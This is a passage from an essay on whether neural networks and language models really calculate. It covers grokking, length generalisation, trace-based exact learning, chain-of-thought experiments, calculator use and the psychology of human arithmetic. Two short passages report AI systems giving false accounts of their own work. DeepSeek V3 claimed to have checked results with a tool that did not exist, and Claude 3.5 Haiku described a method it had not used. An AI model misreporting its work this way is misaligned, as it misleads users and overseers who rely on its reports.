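Modular multiplication fits the pattern, though it didn't seem to at first. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that networks turn multiplication into addition. With a modulus of 7, for example, every number except 0 is a power of 3. Since 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, the product 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5 modulo 7. So a network can multiply by adding exponents on a circle. Earlier analyses found a complicated mixture of waves because they arranged the numbers in their usual order instead of by exponent. Power and colleagues had already pointed out that the addition and multiplication tables are the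 same except for the names of the numbers, provided that the multiplication table leaves out 0 and its modulus is one larger.

All these tables are finite. With a modulus of 113, a researcher can test all 12,769 sums, and a printed table would work as well as the network. Each number is a single token, so there are no columns or carries, and the network has no token for 200. Grokking shows that gradient descent can replace memorised answers with a general rule, but not that it can find a procedure for numbers of any length.

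### Longer numbers than in training

Addition has no largest case, so the natural test is length generalisation, meaning whether a model can add numbers longer than those it was trained on. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) made the task easier by writing answers backwards, and McLeish and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, improved how the network represents each digit's position. György and colleagues call both major advances but note that neither achieved perfect length generalisation, even though both simplified the task and tailored the training to it.

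*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) studied this question using a restricted version of RASP, on the grounds that functions with short RASP programs are easy for transformers to represent. Such a function may still be hard to learn from examples.

*Differentiable Exact Learning* reviews the best results with transformers. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sums of up to 40 digits, and the transformers got more than 98% of 100-digit sums right. In *Position Coupling*, Cho and colleagues (2024) achieved more than 95% accuracy on numbers six to seven times as long as those in training. In a larger experiment, they trained on up to 160 digits and reached 500 digits. Multiplication is harder. In a second paper, Cho and colleagues trained networks to multiply two numbers of up to 10 digits.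 Their typical network got at least 78% of products right when one number had up to 20 digits and the other up to 15.

These results are much better than those of Barman and colleagues' small models, whose accuracy collapsed when the numbers were a few digits longer than in training. But the results are still averages over test sums, and accuracy falls as the numbers get longer.

Even a perfect test score doesn't prove that a network has learned an exact procedure. In 2015 Łukasz Kaiser and Ilya Sutskever introduced the Neural GPU, a different kind of network from a language model. It trained on binary numbers of up to 20 bits and then made no mistakes on random sums of 2,000 bits. A year later, Price, Zaremba and Sutskever found that it failed when a carry had to pass through many columns in a row. Random testing would almost never reveal this problem, because a carry through at least 40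 columns in a row occurs in fewer than one in a billion random sums of 2,000 bits.

### Why ordinary training misses the middle digits of a product

A network can fail to learn a method for multiplication even when it is able to represent one. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers, with all numbers written backwards. When the training examples contained only questions and answers, the two-layer network got about 1% of new products right. A twelve-layer network did no better.

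The researchers tracked the loss for each digit of the answer. The network soon learned the units, tens and leading digit, and later the hundreds. It never learned the four digits between the hundreds and the leading digit, although all the remaining loss came from them.

The middle digits depend on more of the input than the last few do. To get the thousands digit of 8331 × 5015 = 41,779,965, the network has to combine four products, 1 × 5, 3 × 0, 3 × 1 and 8 × 5, which add up to 48. It also needs the carry from the hundreds column, which depends on six more products. Here that carry is 1, so the total is 49, which Bai and colleagues call the running sum. The network needs only this sum to work out the current digit, 9, and the next carry, 4.

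A probe couldn't read the running sum accurately from the failed network. Changing one digit of the question also had too little effect on the middle digits of its answer, which suggests that the network wasn't using all the digits it needed. Bai and colleagues conclude that training was stuck in a local optimum, where small changes to the parameters no longer helped.

The same two-layer design got all 1,000 test products right after a different kind of training. At first, the examples included written working between the question and the answer. After each pass through the data, the researchers removed eight more tokens from the start of this working, until only the question and answer were left. The trained network multiplied pairs of digits in its first layer and kept the results at earlier positions in the text. Its second layer collected the products it needed for each digit of the answer.

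Bai and colleagues then tried to get the same result without any written working. They attached a small readout to two attention components in the second layer and added a second loss that measured how far the readout was from the correct running sum. At the thousands digit in the example above, the target would be 49. With this addition, the network got 99% of products right.

A two-layer transformer therefore has enough capacity for this task, and the difficulty lay in training. However, the extra loss supplies the intermediate value that makes the task manageable, so its designer must already know how to multiply. Ordinary training doesn't always fail this badly. MathGLM, a far larger network trained on far more examples, got about 95% of four-digit products right from answers alone. Bai and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish exactness, because even 1,000 correct answers out of 1,000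 are compatible with an error rate of about 0.3%. They also didn't test numbers longer than four digits.

### Gold's theorem and why steps help

Intermediate steps also matter in the mathematical theory of learning. In 1967 E. Mark Gold studied learners that receive examples one at a time and propose a rule after each. A learner succeeds if it eventually reaches a correct rule and keeps it. Gold proved that no learning program that sees only inputs and outputs can succeed on every computable function, even if it can choose the inputs.

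The proof works by building a function that defeats a given learning program. The function outputs 0 for each input until the program produces a rule that predicts 0 for some later input. The function outputs 1 for that input, then returns to 0 until the program makes another such prediction, and so on. (If the program never makes such a prediction, it fails on the function that is always 0.) The program's rules keep turning out wrong, so it never settles on a correct one. The function is still computable, because anyone can work out its values by running the learning program and checking its predictions.

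A trace avoids this problem because it records every step of a procedure. For someone adding on squared paper, it would list each symbol the person reads, what they write in its place, and where they move next. A learner with only inputs and outputs may have to run a candidate procedure without knowing whether it will ever finish. With a trace, it can check a candidate step by step and reject it at the first difference. The learner can therefore try all possible procedures, smallest first, until one matches every trace. As *Differentiable Exact Learning* reports, Papazov and Flammarion proved in 2025 that this strategy works for every computable function, although the search time grows exponentially with the procedure's size.

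Gold's theorem doesn't prevent a network from learning addition from answers alone. It applies to learners that must be able to learn any computable function. A learner that always guesses addition would fail on most functions, but it would be right from the start if the examples were sums.

### Exact addition from small steps

*Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis, 2025) proves that a simple kind of network can learn binary addition exactly if each training example shows one small part of the method. The method first adds every column without carrying, then moves each carry one place to the left and adds again until no carries remain. For 2 + 3, which is 10 + 11 in binary, adding without carrying gives 01, and the carry moved left is 100. Adding these gives 101, or 5.

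The training examples, called templates, each give a fact about a single column, such as that 1 plus 1 leaves 0 and carries 1. Adding two 10-bit numbers requires 40 templates, although there are more than a million such pairs. During a sum, the network receives all the current bits and outputs the next state. A program rounds each output to 0 or 1 and feeds the result back in. The rounding removes small errors before they build up, as in a digital circuit.

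The proof uses a formula for the average output of trained two-layer networks as their width approaches infinity. Templates that match the current bits push the output towards the right result, and those that don't match push slightly against it. In binary addition, the average output gives the right result as long as fewer than four non-matching templates interfere with the same bit, and at most one ever does. Individual networks vary around the average because they start from random parameters, so the method averages the outputs of many networks. The number required grows with the square of the number of bits. The probability of correct results for all inputs can be made as close to 100% as desired, but never exactly 100%.

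These networks stay in the kernel regime, where Mohamadi and colleagues proved that learning modular addition requires training on a fixed share of all possible sums. The two results are compatible because Back de Luca and colleagues chose their examples so that comparing an input with the templates is enough.

This choice also limits what the result shows. The templates contain the whole rule for a column, and the researchers supplied the repetition, the rounding and an encoding that keeps the templates apart, so the network only has to learn the individual steps. Each network works only for a fixed number of bits, so longer numbers require a new one. The researchers checked the formula for addition numerically, but the only real networks they trained for the paper learned to rearrange bits.

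### From three digits to 5,000

The networks in *Differentiable Exact Learning* have to work out more of the procedure themselves. A small network, called a controller, moves around a grid that resembles squared paper. At each step it reads the symbol in one cell, writes a symbol there, and moves to another cell or stops. Its memory is a list of numbers, which it updates by the rule

hₜ = A[xₜ] hₜ₋₁

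Here xₜ is the symbol the controller reads, hₜ₋₁ is its memory before the step, and A[xₜ] is a matrix of adjustable parameters for that symbol. Other matrices determine what the controller writes and where it moves.

The researchers wrote programs that add and multiply by the school methods, and recorded what these programs read, wrote and did next, but not their internal states. The trace available to a controller therefore shows that the program wrote a 4 after reading an 8 and a 6, but not that the program is now carrying a 1. The controller has to develop its own way of storing the carry.

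Researchers trained a controller with 8,227 parameters on 250 traces of decimal addition, using numbers of at most three digits. In several runs, the trained controllers could add 5,000-digit numbers, the longest tested. For multiplication, training on 10,000 traces with numbers of up to five digits was enough for controllers to multiply 1,000-digit numbers.

The tests included numbers made of one repeated digit, which can expose long-carry failures that random sums miss. Adding two 5,000-digit numbers made only of nines takes about 50 million steps, and the successful controllers got every step right. Some training runs failed, and training for longer didn't always help. Two older kinds of recurrent network, which also update a memory at each step, reached the same limits on binary arithmetic, so the result doesn't depend on this design.

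It isn't obvious why three digits should be enough. The researchers constructed binary controllers that match every trace up to the training length but stop too early on longer numbers, a mechanical version of quus. Some of the networks they trained were large enough to learn these false procedures. Yet five out of six setups with larger networks reached the testing limit for addition, and five out of six for multiplication. The examples didn't rule out the false procedures, so something about the design of the networks or gradient descent must favour the general one, though the researchers leave open what it is.

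A network that succeeds on 5,000-digit numbers may still fail on longer ones. The researchers proved that no algorithm can calculate, for every pair of controllers, how long the test inputs must be to show that the two always agree. They therefore extracted a simpler procedure from each trained network by treating each group of nearby memory states as a single state, which produced a finite list of states and the transitions between them. They proved that the extracted procedures add and multiply numbers of any length correctly, in binary and decimal. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote the proofs, the researchers checked them, and a program verified the individual transitions.

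The proofs about the extracted procedures apply to the networks themselves only if a network's memory keeps following the states of its extracted procedure, however long the calculation. The researchers tested this condition but didn't prove it.

A network had already learned exact addition from traces in 2017, when Cai, Shin and Song trained one on 200 traces of sums with at most three digits, tested it on sums of 5,000 digits and proved it correct. Their traces also recorded which part of the program was running at each moment. *Differentiable Exact Learning* omits this information and adds proofs for multiplication.

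Both successes depend on much more than ordinary questions and answers. In the newer work, someone first had to write a correct program and record its steps. The grid stores the digits and can grow without limit, so the controller only has to remember a little at a time. The controllers also aren't transformers, which the researchers say have trouble tracking a state that changes at every step.

### What is left of the critics' case

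Chollet's doubt that training can turn addition into a continuous transformation is wrong as a general claim. Gradient descent set the controllers' continuous parameters, and the best controllers carried correctly through 5,000 digits. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied is also a counterexample to the idea that neural networks can only generalise by similarity. But Chollet and Marcus were mainly discussing transformers that learn from sums and answers, and these still lose accuracy on numbers much longer than those in training, even when researchers design the training for addition.

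In Yudkowsky's parable, learning is a way to avoid understanding addition. Grokking shows that this can work, because Nanda and colleagues found that a network had learned the rotation method without anyone teaching it. But only someone who already knew how to add could have written the templates and traces.

The theorems of György and colleagues still hold, because they concern random questions with answers, not templates or traces. Their proposal to stop optimising for average performance is now less convincing, because the controllers were trained on an ordinary average loss over short traces. The kind of data and the design of the network made the difference.

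None of these proofs covers a language model. Language models learn from text that contains worked sums, which resemble traces, but also sums with only an answer. A model that has to answer immediately also has no grid for storing its intermediate results.

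## Does it count if the model writes out steps or uses a calculator?

A model that can write out steps before it answers can use them in place of the grid, because it can read back what it has written. Researchers call these written steps a scratchpad or a chain of thought.

### One column at a time

Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, trained transformers to write out long addition before giving the sum. In their format, 478 + 356 looks like this ("C" stands for the carry):

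| What the model writes | What it has just done |
|---|---|
| 4 7 8 + 3 5 6 , C: 0 | Copied the problem |
| 4 7 + 3 5 , 4 C: 1 | 8 + 6 + 0 = 14 |
| 4 + 3 , 3 4 C: 1 | 7 + 5 + 1 = 13 |
| , 8 3 4 C: 0 | 4 + 3 + 1 = 8 |
| 0 8 3 4 | Put the last carry in front |
| 8 3 4 | Given the answer |

Each line depends only on the one above it. To write the third line, the model adds 7, 5 and the carry of 1, which are all in the text, and copies everything else. The carry from the units is already worked out, so the model never has to look ahead through a chain of columns. Longer numbers also get more lines, and therefore more forward passes. Nye and colleagues also expected small errors to build up less, because the model has to write a definite digit at each step.

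The format is wasteful because the model repeatedly copies the unfinished part of the problem. The first four lines above contain 18 digits. The equivalent lines would contain 15,150 digits for two 100-digit numbers and about 1.5 million for two 1,000-digit numbers. GPT-6.1 Sol added 1,000-digit numbers within a limit of 32,768 tokens in Mohsenvand's test, so it must have used something more compact.

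Writing out steps also reduces what a model has to learn. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) gives the example of 4 × 23. A model can work out 4 × 2 × 10 = 80 and 4 × 3 = 12, then add the results to get 92. A model that has learned single-digit products, multiplication by 10 and addition can do this even if its training data contained no product of a one-digit and a two-digit number. According to the paper, the memory needed to multiply without steps grows with the square of the number of digits, but with steps it stays about the same.

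Nye and colleagues trained their models on 100,000 sums of numbers with up to eight digits, then tested them on nine- and ten-digit numbers. Models that learned from answers alone failed completely on the longer numbers, even with a billion parameters. Models that wrote out the steps did better as their size increased.

Akyürek and Akyürek (2022), in *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers*, tried to get the same benefit without training by putting three worked sums into the prompt of a version of GPT-3. The steps didn't help with numbers written as usual. When they put commas between the digits, GPT-3 could no longer add from examples that showed only answers. The worked steps then helped a lot, though not enough to match its accuracy on ordinary numbers without steps. GPT-3 evidently had some way of adding numbers in their usual form, and the column method helped only where that way didn't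 work.

Akyürek and Akyürek then found that accuracy fell when the worked examples left out the digit and carry for each column, or the label showing which number was the carry. Accuracy depended on the intermediate values being in the text and easy to identify. Telling GPT-3 that it was a perfect calculator, rather than a robot, made little or no difference.

### How far the steps reach

Developers have since trained models to write out long working on their own, and the size of the numbers they can multiply has grown quickly. In the University of Waterloo's *Q&A with the Experts*, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng says that GPT-4o struggled with four-digit numbers, while o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, began to struggle beyond nine digits. By October 2026, the three leading models in Mohsenvand's test made no mistakes on products of up to 20 digits.

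Even strong models can still multiply only short numbers without writing out steps. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models get more than 90% of three-digit products right when they answer immediately, but that five-digit products are beyond frontier models. Multiplying two five-digit numbers by the school method takes 25 single-digit multiplications, and multiplying two 20-digit numbers takes 400, so by this measure writing out steps has extended the models' range at least sixteenfold.

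This comparison depends on the models having had no calculator. Bai and colleagues caution that some commercial models may use tools to multiply long numbers. Mohsenvand mentions no tools in describing the setup, which makes those results better evidence than sanand0's informal test, where the tool settings are unclear.

Ni found that extra thinking helps most with tasks done step by step. On longer inputs, raising Gemini 3's thinking from minimal to high improved its accuracy by 28.7 percentage points on arithmetic and other digit-by-digit procedures, and by 9.3 points on tasks such as comparing numbers or converting them between formats.

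### Small errors in long calculations

One uncorrected mistake in the working usually makes the answer wrong. Errors compound as they do with close carries in addition. If each of t independent steps succeeds with probability p, they all succeed with probability pᵗ. The table applies this formula to long multiplication, counting only the single-digit products.

| Accuracy per step | Two 5-digit numbers (25 steps) | Two 20-digit numbers (400 steps) |
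|---|---|---|
| 99% | 78% | 1.8% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 67% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 96% |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to ask how long a task can get before the success rate falls to s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a 50% success rate, this gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. Raising accuracy from 99.9% to 99.99% would barely show up in a test of single steps, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

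They measured this with a task that requires no planning. The model received a list of five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99, and had to add up the numbers for a given sequence of words. The table shows the longest sequences that models still added correctly at least 80% of the time, and the error rate per step that this implies if the rate is constant.

| Model | Steps | Implied errors per step |
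|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, without working | 6 at most | 1 in 27 or more |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |

The error rate isn't constant. When Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total over many turns of a conversation, errors became more frequent as the task went on, partly because the models' earlier mistakes stayed in the conversation. Inserting wrong totals into the history made later steps less accurate, even in very large models. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were not affected, possibly because they worked out each turn from scratch.

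Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that independent errors fit the data poorly, this time for Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek R1 with thinking on. They propose that a model's attention always picks up a little from irrelevant tokens, that these small errors build up as the text gets longer, and that the model writes a wrong token once their total crosses a threshold. In one simple case, their formula for a task of length c becomes

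accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

where r measures the noise. Suppose a model gets 95% of 20-digit problems right. At 40 digits, a constant error rate would give 90%, but this formula gives 53%. Accuracy stays close to 100% for a while and then drops steeply, which could easily look like a sudden failure to understand the task.

The general formula fitted most of Raju and Netrapalli's tests well, including the multiplication of 7,869 by longer and longer numbers. It failed completely for ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose accuracy varied erratically with the length of the numbers. When the prompt made Gemini follow one fixed method, the formula fitted again. Raju and Netrapalli infer that Gemini normally switches between methods, which is plausible, but the evidence is indirect.

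Keeping better track of each digit's place reduces these errors. When prompted to label each digit with a power of x, so that 478 became 4x² + 7x + 8, the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash multiplied more accurately than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with a plain prompt. Voting among repeated attempts also helps. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), models solved a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, in over a million moves by sampling several proposals for each move and taking a vote. If single proposals are wrong 1% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of three is wrong 0.03% of the time. Getting a model to notice its own mistakes may be harder. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) planted wrong carries and other mistakes in the working for four-digit products, but this did not produce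 the intended self-correction.

### Do the steps produce the answer?

A model could write correct-looking steps and still get its answer some other way. Claude 3.5 Haiku did something similar when it added one way and then described the method taught in school, but it wrote that explanation after giving the answer. Steps written before the answer can affect it, and researchers can test whether they do by changing the steps and checking whether the answer changes.

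Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, trained a small Qwen model to multiply with written steps. It reached nearly perfect accuracy, but the same model trained on answers alone had trouble from three-digit products onward. They then changed one number in the written steps and let the model continue. In 8493 × 7, for example, the units give 3 × 7 = 21, so the carry is 2, the tens give 63 + 2 = 65, and the full product is 59,451. When they changed the carry to 4, the model continued with 63 + 4 = 67 and arrived at 59,471, so it was using the written carry even though it was wrong.

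But the model didn't use everything it wrote. When Zhu and colleagues changed a carry from 0 to 9 while the model was multiplying 7967 by 1000, the next digit changed but the result of the multiplication didn't, apparently because the model had learned to copy any number it multiplies by 1. Shortcuts like this accounted for the largest group of failed interventions. Reducing the working to only numbers and symbols did no harm and sometimes helped.

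An ordinary mistake can show the same dependence. In an example from *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), Qwen3-8B multiplies 62 by 79 and correctly writes the partial products, 558 and 4340, but adds them up to 4858 instead of 4898 and gives 4858 as its final answer. By contrast, Qwen3-32B often gave the right sum after making mistakes in the column-by-column procedure that Barman and colleagues had put in its prompt. Qwen3-32B may have needed the steps less because it could already add many of those numbers without them.

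Extra tokens can help even when they contain no working. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 multiplied four-digit numbers more accurately with meaningless filler tokens before the answer. Filler gives the network more positions at which to compute in parallel, but it doesn't let the network write down a result and continue from it. It is therefore a poor substitute for writing out a long series of steps in which each depends on the one before.

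There is strong reason to think that models rely on their written steps when they correctly multiply two 20-digit numbers. A model that can't multiply two five-digit numbers without writing out steps has no plausible way to get a 40-digit product right unless it uses the steps it writes. When a model can solve a problem without written steps, any steps it does write are much weaker evidence of how it got the answer.

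### Stating a method and carrying it out

Language models could write programs before they could reliably predict what a program would output. Nye and colleagues point out that the models of 2021 did badly at this even when the program solved a task that the model itself could solve. One of their test programs starts with 8 and doubles it twice. On short programs like this, a model trained to predict the output directly was right 20% of the time, compared with 41.5% for one trained to write down each line and the current values.

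Newer models still often fail to follow long procedures. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, gave 15 downloadable models two numbers and a list of instructions, such as "add the two numbers, subtract the second from the result, divide by the second". Average accuracy fell from 63% for five steps to 20% for 95 steps. It also fell by about 24 percentage points when a step could refer to results from up to seven steps back instead of only the most recent ones. Many replies contained no answer, or fewer steps than the instructions listed.

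The test itself caused part of the fall. Panda and colleagues kept procedures that divide by zero or run into infinite values, and repeated multiplication can produce numbers far too long to write out. But the models were given the complete method, so not knowing it can't explain the fall.

Sinha and colleagues argue that people mistake failures of execution like these for failures of reasoning. That is a fair defence of a model's ability to plan, but it helps less in a dispute about calculation, because calculating means carrying out the steps. A model that explains long multiplication perfectly but gets the product wrong has shown only that it can state the algorithm.

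### Who calculates when a model uses a calculator?

Many models can also send a sum to a calculator or write a program for a computer to run. The table shows what the model does and what the calculator or computer does in each case.

| | Chooses the operation | Sets out the method | Carries out the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers at once | Model | Nobody | Model |
| Model writes its working | Model | Model | Model |
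| Model writes a program that adds column by column | Model | Model | Computer |
| Model sends 478 + 356 to a calculator | Model | Calculator's designers | Calculator |

Writing out steps is easier to judge than using a calculator. The classical account of calculation describes a person working with paper and pencil, and we credit the sum to the person. If a model follows a sound method on its own scratchpad, it is calculating in the same sense as a clerk who multiplies on paper.

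The calculator is the harder case because one can object that the model has delegated the calculation. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers offer a way to answer this objection in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagine two people who want to visit a museum in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so it is part of his mind. In their view, a process outside the head counts as thinking if we would call it thinking had it happened inside. One of their examples is long multiplication with pen and paper.

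They accept Otto's notebook only because he always has it with him, finds things in it easily, trusts it automatically, and endorsed its contents when he wrote them down. A model's scratchpad meets these conditions fairly well. The model wrote it and rereads it at every pass, and in Zhu and colleagues' experiment it usually relied on even a forged carry. A calculator meets them only if the model reliably uses it, and Bie and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes failed to use its code tool or miscopied the result.

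Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa replied in *The Bounds of Cognition* (2001) that using something doesn't make it part of one's mind. They argued that Otto's notes, unlike thoughts, have meaning only because people agree on what the marks stand for. Notebooks also lack typical features of human memory, such as the tendency to recall the first and last items of a list best. In a later essay they joked that, by Clark's logic, a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician.

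Even if Clark and Chalmers are right that a mind can include its tools, and the network and calculator together form a system that adds 478 and 356, the network itself only chooses the operation and copies the result. A calculator can replace a missing ability to calculate, whereas written notes extend an existing one. Without paper, a clerk can't multiply 20-digit numbers but can still do each single step. Someone who only knows which keys to press can't do any of those steps without the calculator.

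Defenders of calculator use can reply that this is the wrong standard. An engineer who uses a spreadsheet is no worse at arithmetic for it, and the skill lies in knowing what to calculate, setting it up and noticing when the result is absurd. A model can be worse than another at calculation but better at this skill. GPT-5.4 scored well below Gemini 3 at minimal thinking on Ni's isolated number tasks, with 76.6% against 92.5% on the shorter inputs. But on school word problems, where a model has to work out which operations to use, GPT-5.4 got 96.8% right and Gemini got 26.4%.

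Some evidence suggests that models also choose sensible methods. sanand0 saw OpenAI's o3-mini replace 8,901,234 with 9,000,000 − 98,766 to make a multiplication easier. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) compared how readily two Qwen models continue with the opening words of different methods. Both favoured splitting a number into parts, as in 47 × 36 = 40 × 36 + 7 × 36. Extra training on one particular method made them less accurate. Favouring a method's opening words is weaker evidence than using the method well, though.

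Checking is the part of the skill with the least evidence behind it. sanand0 also reports that DeepSeek V3 claimed to have double-checked its results with a "reliable computational tool" that didn't exist. A calculator helps only with the problems that someone has thought to give it. Bie and colleagues grant that tools can probably solve the particular difficulties with addition, but see those difficulties as a sign of weaknesses that nobody can fully anticipate. Sinha and colleagues add that much reasoning is too loosely defined to turn into a program, and that a model must carry out its own steps reliably even to call the right tool.

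## Do people calculate or approximate?

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate with a memorised fact about last digits. Few people do long addition in their heads either. If people also rely on memory, estimates and partial rules, a model's use of these methods doesn't by itself show that it doesn't understand arithmetic.

### Estimating without number words

Psychologists distinguish exact arithmetic, which people learn with words and digits, from the approximate number sense, an ability to estimate how many things there are without counting. Infants and many animals also have this number sense. The error in its estimates grows in proportion to the quantity, so telling 40 dots from 80 is about as easy as telling 20 from 40.

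Pica, Lemer and colleagues (2004), in *Exact and Approximate Arithmetic in an Amazonian Indigene Group*, studied this ability in speakers of Mundurukú, a language of the Brazilian Amazon that has number words only for one to five. Speakers use some of these words loosely. The word for five means "one hand", and people also used it for six to nine dots. When they saw five dots, they used it only 28% of the time.

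Pica tested 55 Mundurukú people in several villages, and ten French speakers took the same tests for comparison. In one test, participants watched two large sets of dots disappear into a can and judged whether the total was more or less than a third set. Every Mundurukú group, including adults and children who had never been taught arithmetic, got at least 80.7% of these right, and they were as precise as the French speakers.

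The results for exact subtraction were very different. Participants saw a set of up to eight dots, saw how many to take away, and chose whether none, one or two were left. The Mundurukú were nearly always right when the set had fewer than four dots. When it had eight, they were right 49.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The size of the set made little difference to the French participants' accuracy.

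A simple equation fits the Mundurukú results. It assumes that a person estimates each quantity imprecisely, subtracts one estimate from the other, and picks the answer that best fits the result. *The Shape of Addition* similarly explains Qwen3-4B's carries as the result of rounding an imprecise quantity to a whole number. Both methods work only when the possible answers are far enough apart to distinguish despite the noise in the estimates.

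Pica and colleagues think that number words alone don't make arithmetic exact, because the Mundurukú have a word for five and still use it approximately. The Mundurukú lack a routine for counting, which pairs each object with exactly one word. American Scientist's *Can You Count Your Chickens?* reports a dispute about what this means. Pica accused Peter Gordon, who had studied another Amazonian people, the Pirahã, of treating the difference as one of innate competence. Stanislas Dehaene, one of Pica's co-authors, found this contrast excessive and said that the Mundurukú simply hadn't invented the "tool" of counting.

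### Exact sums and language

Exact sums also seem to depend on language in people who can count. In an experiment published in 1999, eight Russian-English bilinguals practised a dozen two-digit sums in one of their languages. Some chose between the right total and one that was off by ten. Others chose the multiple of ten closest to the total, and the wrong option was 30 away. After two days, both groups answered much faster.

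The researchers then tested everyone in both languages and on new sums. People who had practised exact answers were slower in the other language and on sums they hadn't practised. Those who had practised estimating were not slower in either case. A second experiment found the same slowdowns for adding in base 6 or base 8. So even in a task governed by a rule, people had learned something about the particular examples from two days of practice. Spelke and Tsivkin (2001) similarly concluded from bilingual training that language plays a role in learning large exact numbers, but not in the approximate sense of number that people share with other mammals.

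The 1999 work also included brain scans of seven French students. When the students estimated single-digit sums, they made more use of areas in both parietal lobes that also take part in spatial tasks. When they looked for exact answers to the same sums, they made more use of an area in the left frontal lobe that is also active when people associate words. In other students, recordings of the brain's electrical activity differed between the two tasks within a quarter of a second, before any candidate answers appeared on the screen, so the difference didn't come only from choosing an answer. But the two systems also work together, as larger exact sums increased activity in the parietal areas too.

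Adults may not need language to calculate. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) cites a 2005 study of patients who had lost most of their grammar after brain damage but could still work out nested expressions. People may need language to learn exact arithmetic but much less of it to do arithmetic later.

Kisako and colleagues looked for a similar separation in five small language models by tracing which internal connections mattered for each task. The connections for "2 * 1 + 3" resembled those for "two times one plus three", but differed from those the models used to spell out the same expression without calculating it. The arithmetic connections also had little in common with those for grammar, such as choosing "are" after "the keys on the cabinet", even though the models learned arithmetic from text. This separation doesn't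 show whether the arithmetic connections carry out a sound procedure or a set of heuristics.

### How adults add single digits

An adult who adds 5 and 7 may remember that the answer is 12, split the sum into 5 + 5 = 10 and 10 + 2 = 12, or count up from 5. *When is working memory important for arithmetic?* explains that splitting and counting require holding intermediate results in mind, whereas recall takes a single step.

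People mostly report recalling the answer. In *Give or Take*, participants said they had remembered the answer to 63% of additions, counted for 24%, and transformed the sum into an easier one for 10%. Metcalfe (2010) reports that Canadian university students solve up to 40% of basic additions by a procedure, such as turning 5 + 3 into 5 + 1 + 1 + 1. They report using procedures much more often when the sum is written as "six + seven" than when it is written in digits. People's methods can therefore depend on notation, as models' do. But someone who can't recall the answer in an unusual notation can still count, while many models that failed when letters replaced digits seemed to have no other method.

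Larger numbers make people slower and less accurate, which psychologists call the problem-size effect. *Finger Tracking Reveals the Covert Stages of Mental Arithmetic* describes a classic experiment in which first graders took about 410 milliseconds longer for each unit added to the smaller number, as one would expect if they counted up from the larger number. Adults took only 20 milliseconds longer per unit, which seemed too fast for counting, so the researchers concluded that adults remember the answers.

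Some psychologists now doubt that adults remember the answers to small sums. Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet timed 90 adults on every sum from 1 + 1 to 9 + 9. For 51 of them, who said they almost always remembered small sums, response times on sums of two different numbers no larger than 4 rose by 46 milliseconds for each unit of the total. The researchers proposed that adults count these sums so quickly that they mistake counting for remembering.

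Chen and Campbell (2017), in *"Compacted" procedures for adults' simple addition*, object that the same people took 795 milliseconds to add 1 and 4 but 843 to add 2 and 3. Both totals are 5, so the proposed counting procedure should take the same time for each. They argue that a theory in which similar remembered facts interfere with each other predicts the times better. Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020), in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory*, reply that their critics reached some of these conclusions by leaving out relevant sums. *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development* also supports the view that children's counting can become automatic instead of being replaced by recall.

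After decades of experiments, psychologists still disagree about whether adults calculate 2 + 3 by counting or recall the answer from memory. If they count, they misreport how they add, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it wrote that it had carried a 1.

Models have a problem-size effect as well. In the multiplication test by Bolton and colleagues, accuracy fell as the numbers got longer and, for nearly every size of problem, as the number of carries rose. People usually take longer over a harder sum, but a model that has to answer at once can't. People also become less accurate when they rush, though much less so on easy sums. The French students in the 1999 experiments chose the wrong answer to about 3% to 4% of single-digit additions when they had to respond as quickly as possible.

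### Children's wrong rules

People make systematic mistakes as well as slips. In 1978 John Seely Brown and Richard Burton argued that many of children's wrong answers come from "buggy" procedures, in which the child makes the same small change to the correct method every time. Brown and Burton used models of these bugs to explain children's errors and predict new ones (Chen, Liu and Sonkar, 2026, *MALRULELIB*).

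One such bug concerns borrowing. If the upper digit in a column is too small, the child correctly adds ten to it, but forgets to take one away from the next column on the left. For 408 − 384, this gives:

| Column | Correct method | Wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 8 − 4 = 4 | 8 − 4 = 4 |
| Tens | 10 − 8 = 2 | 10 − 8 = 2 |
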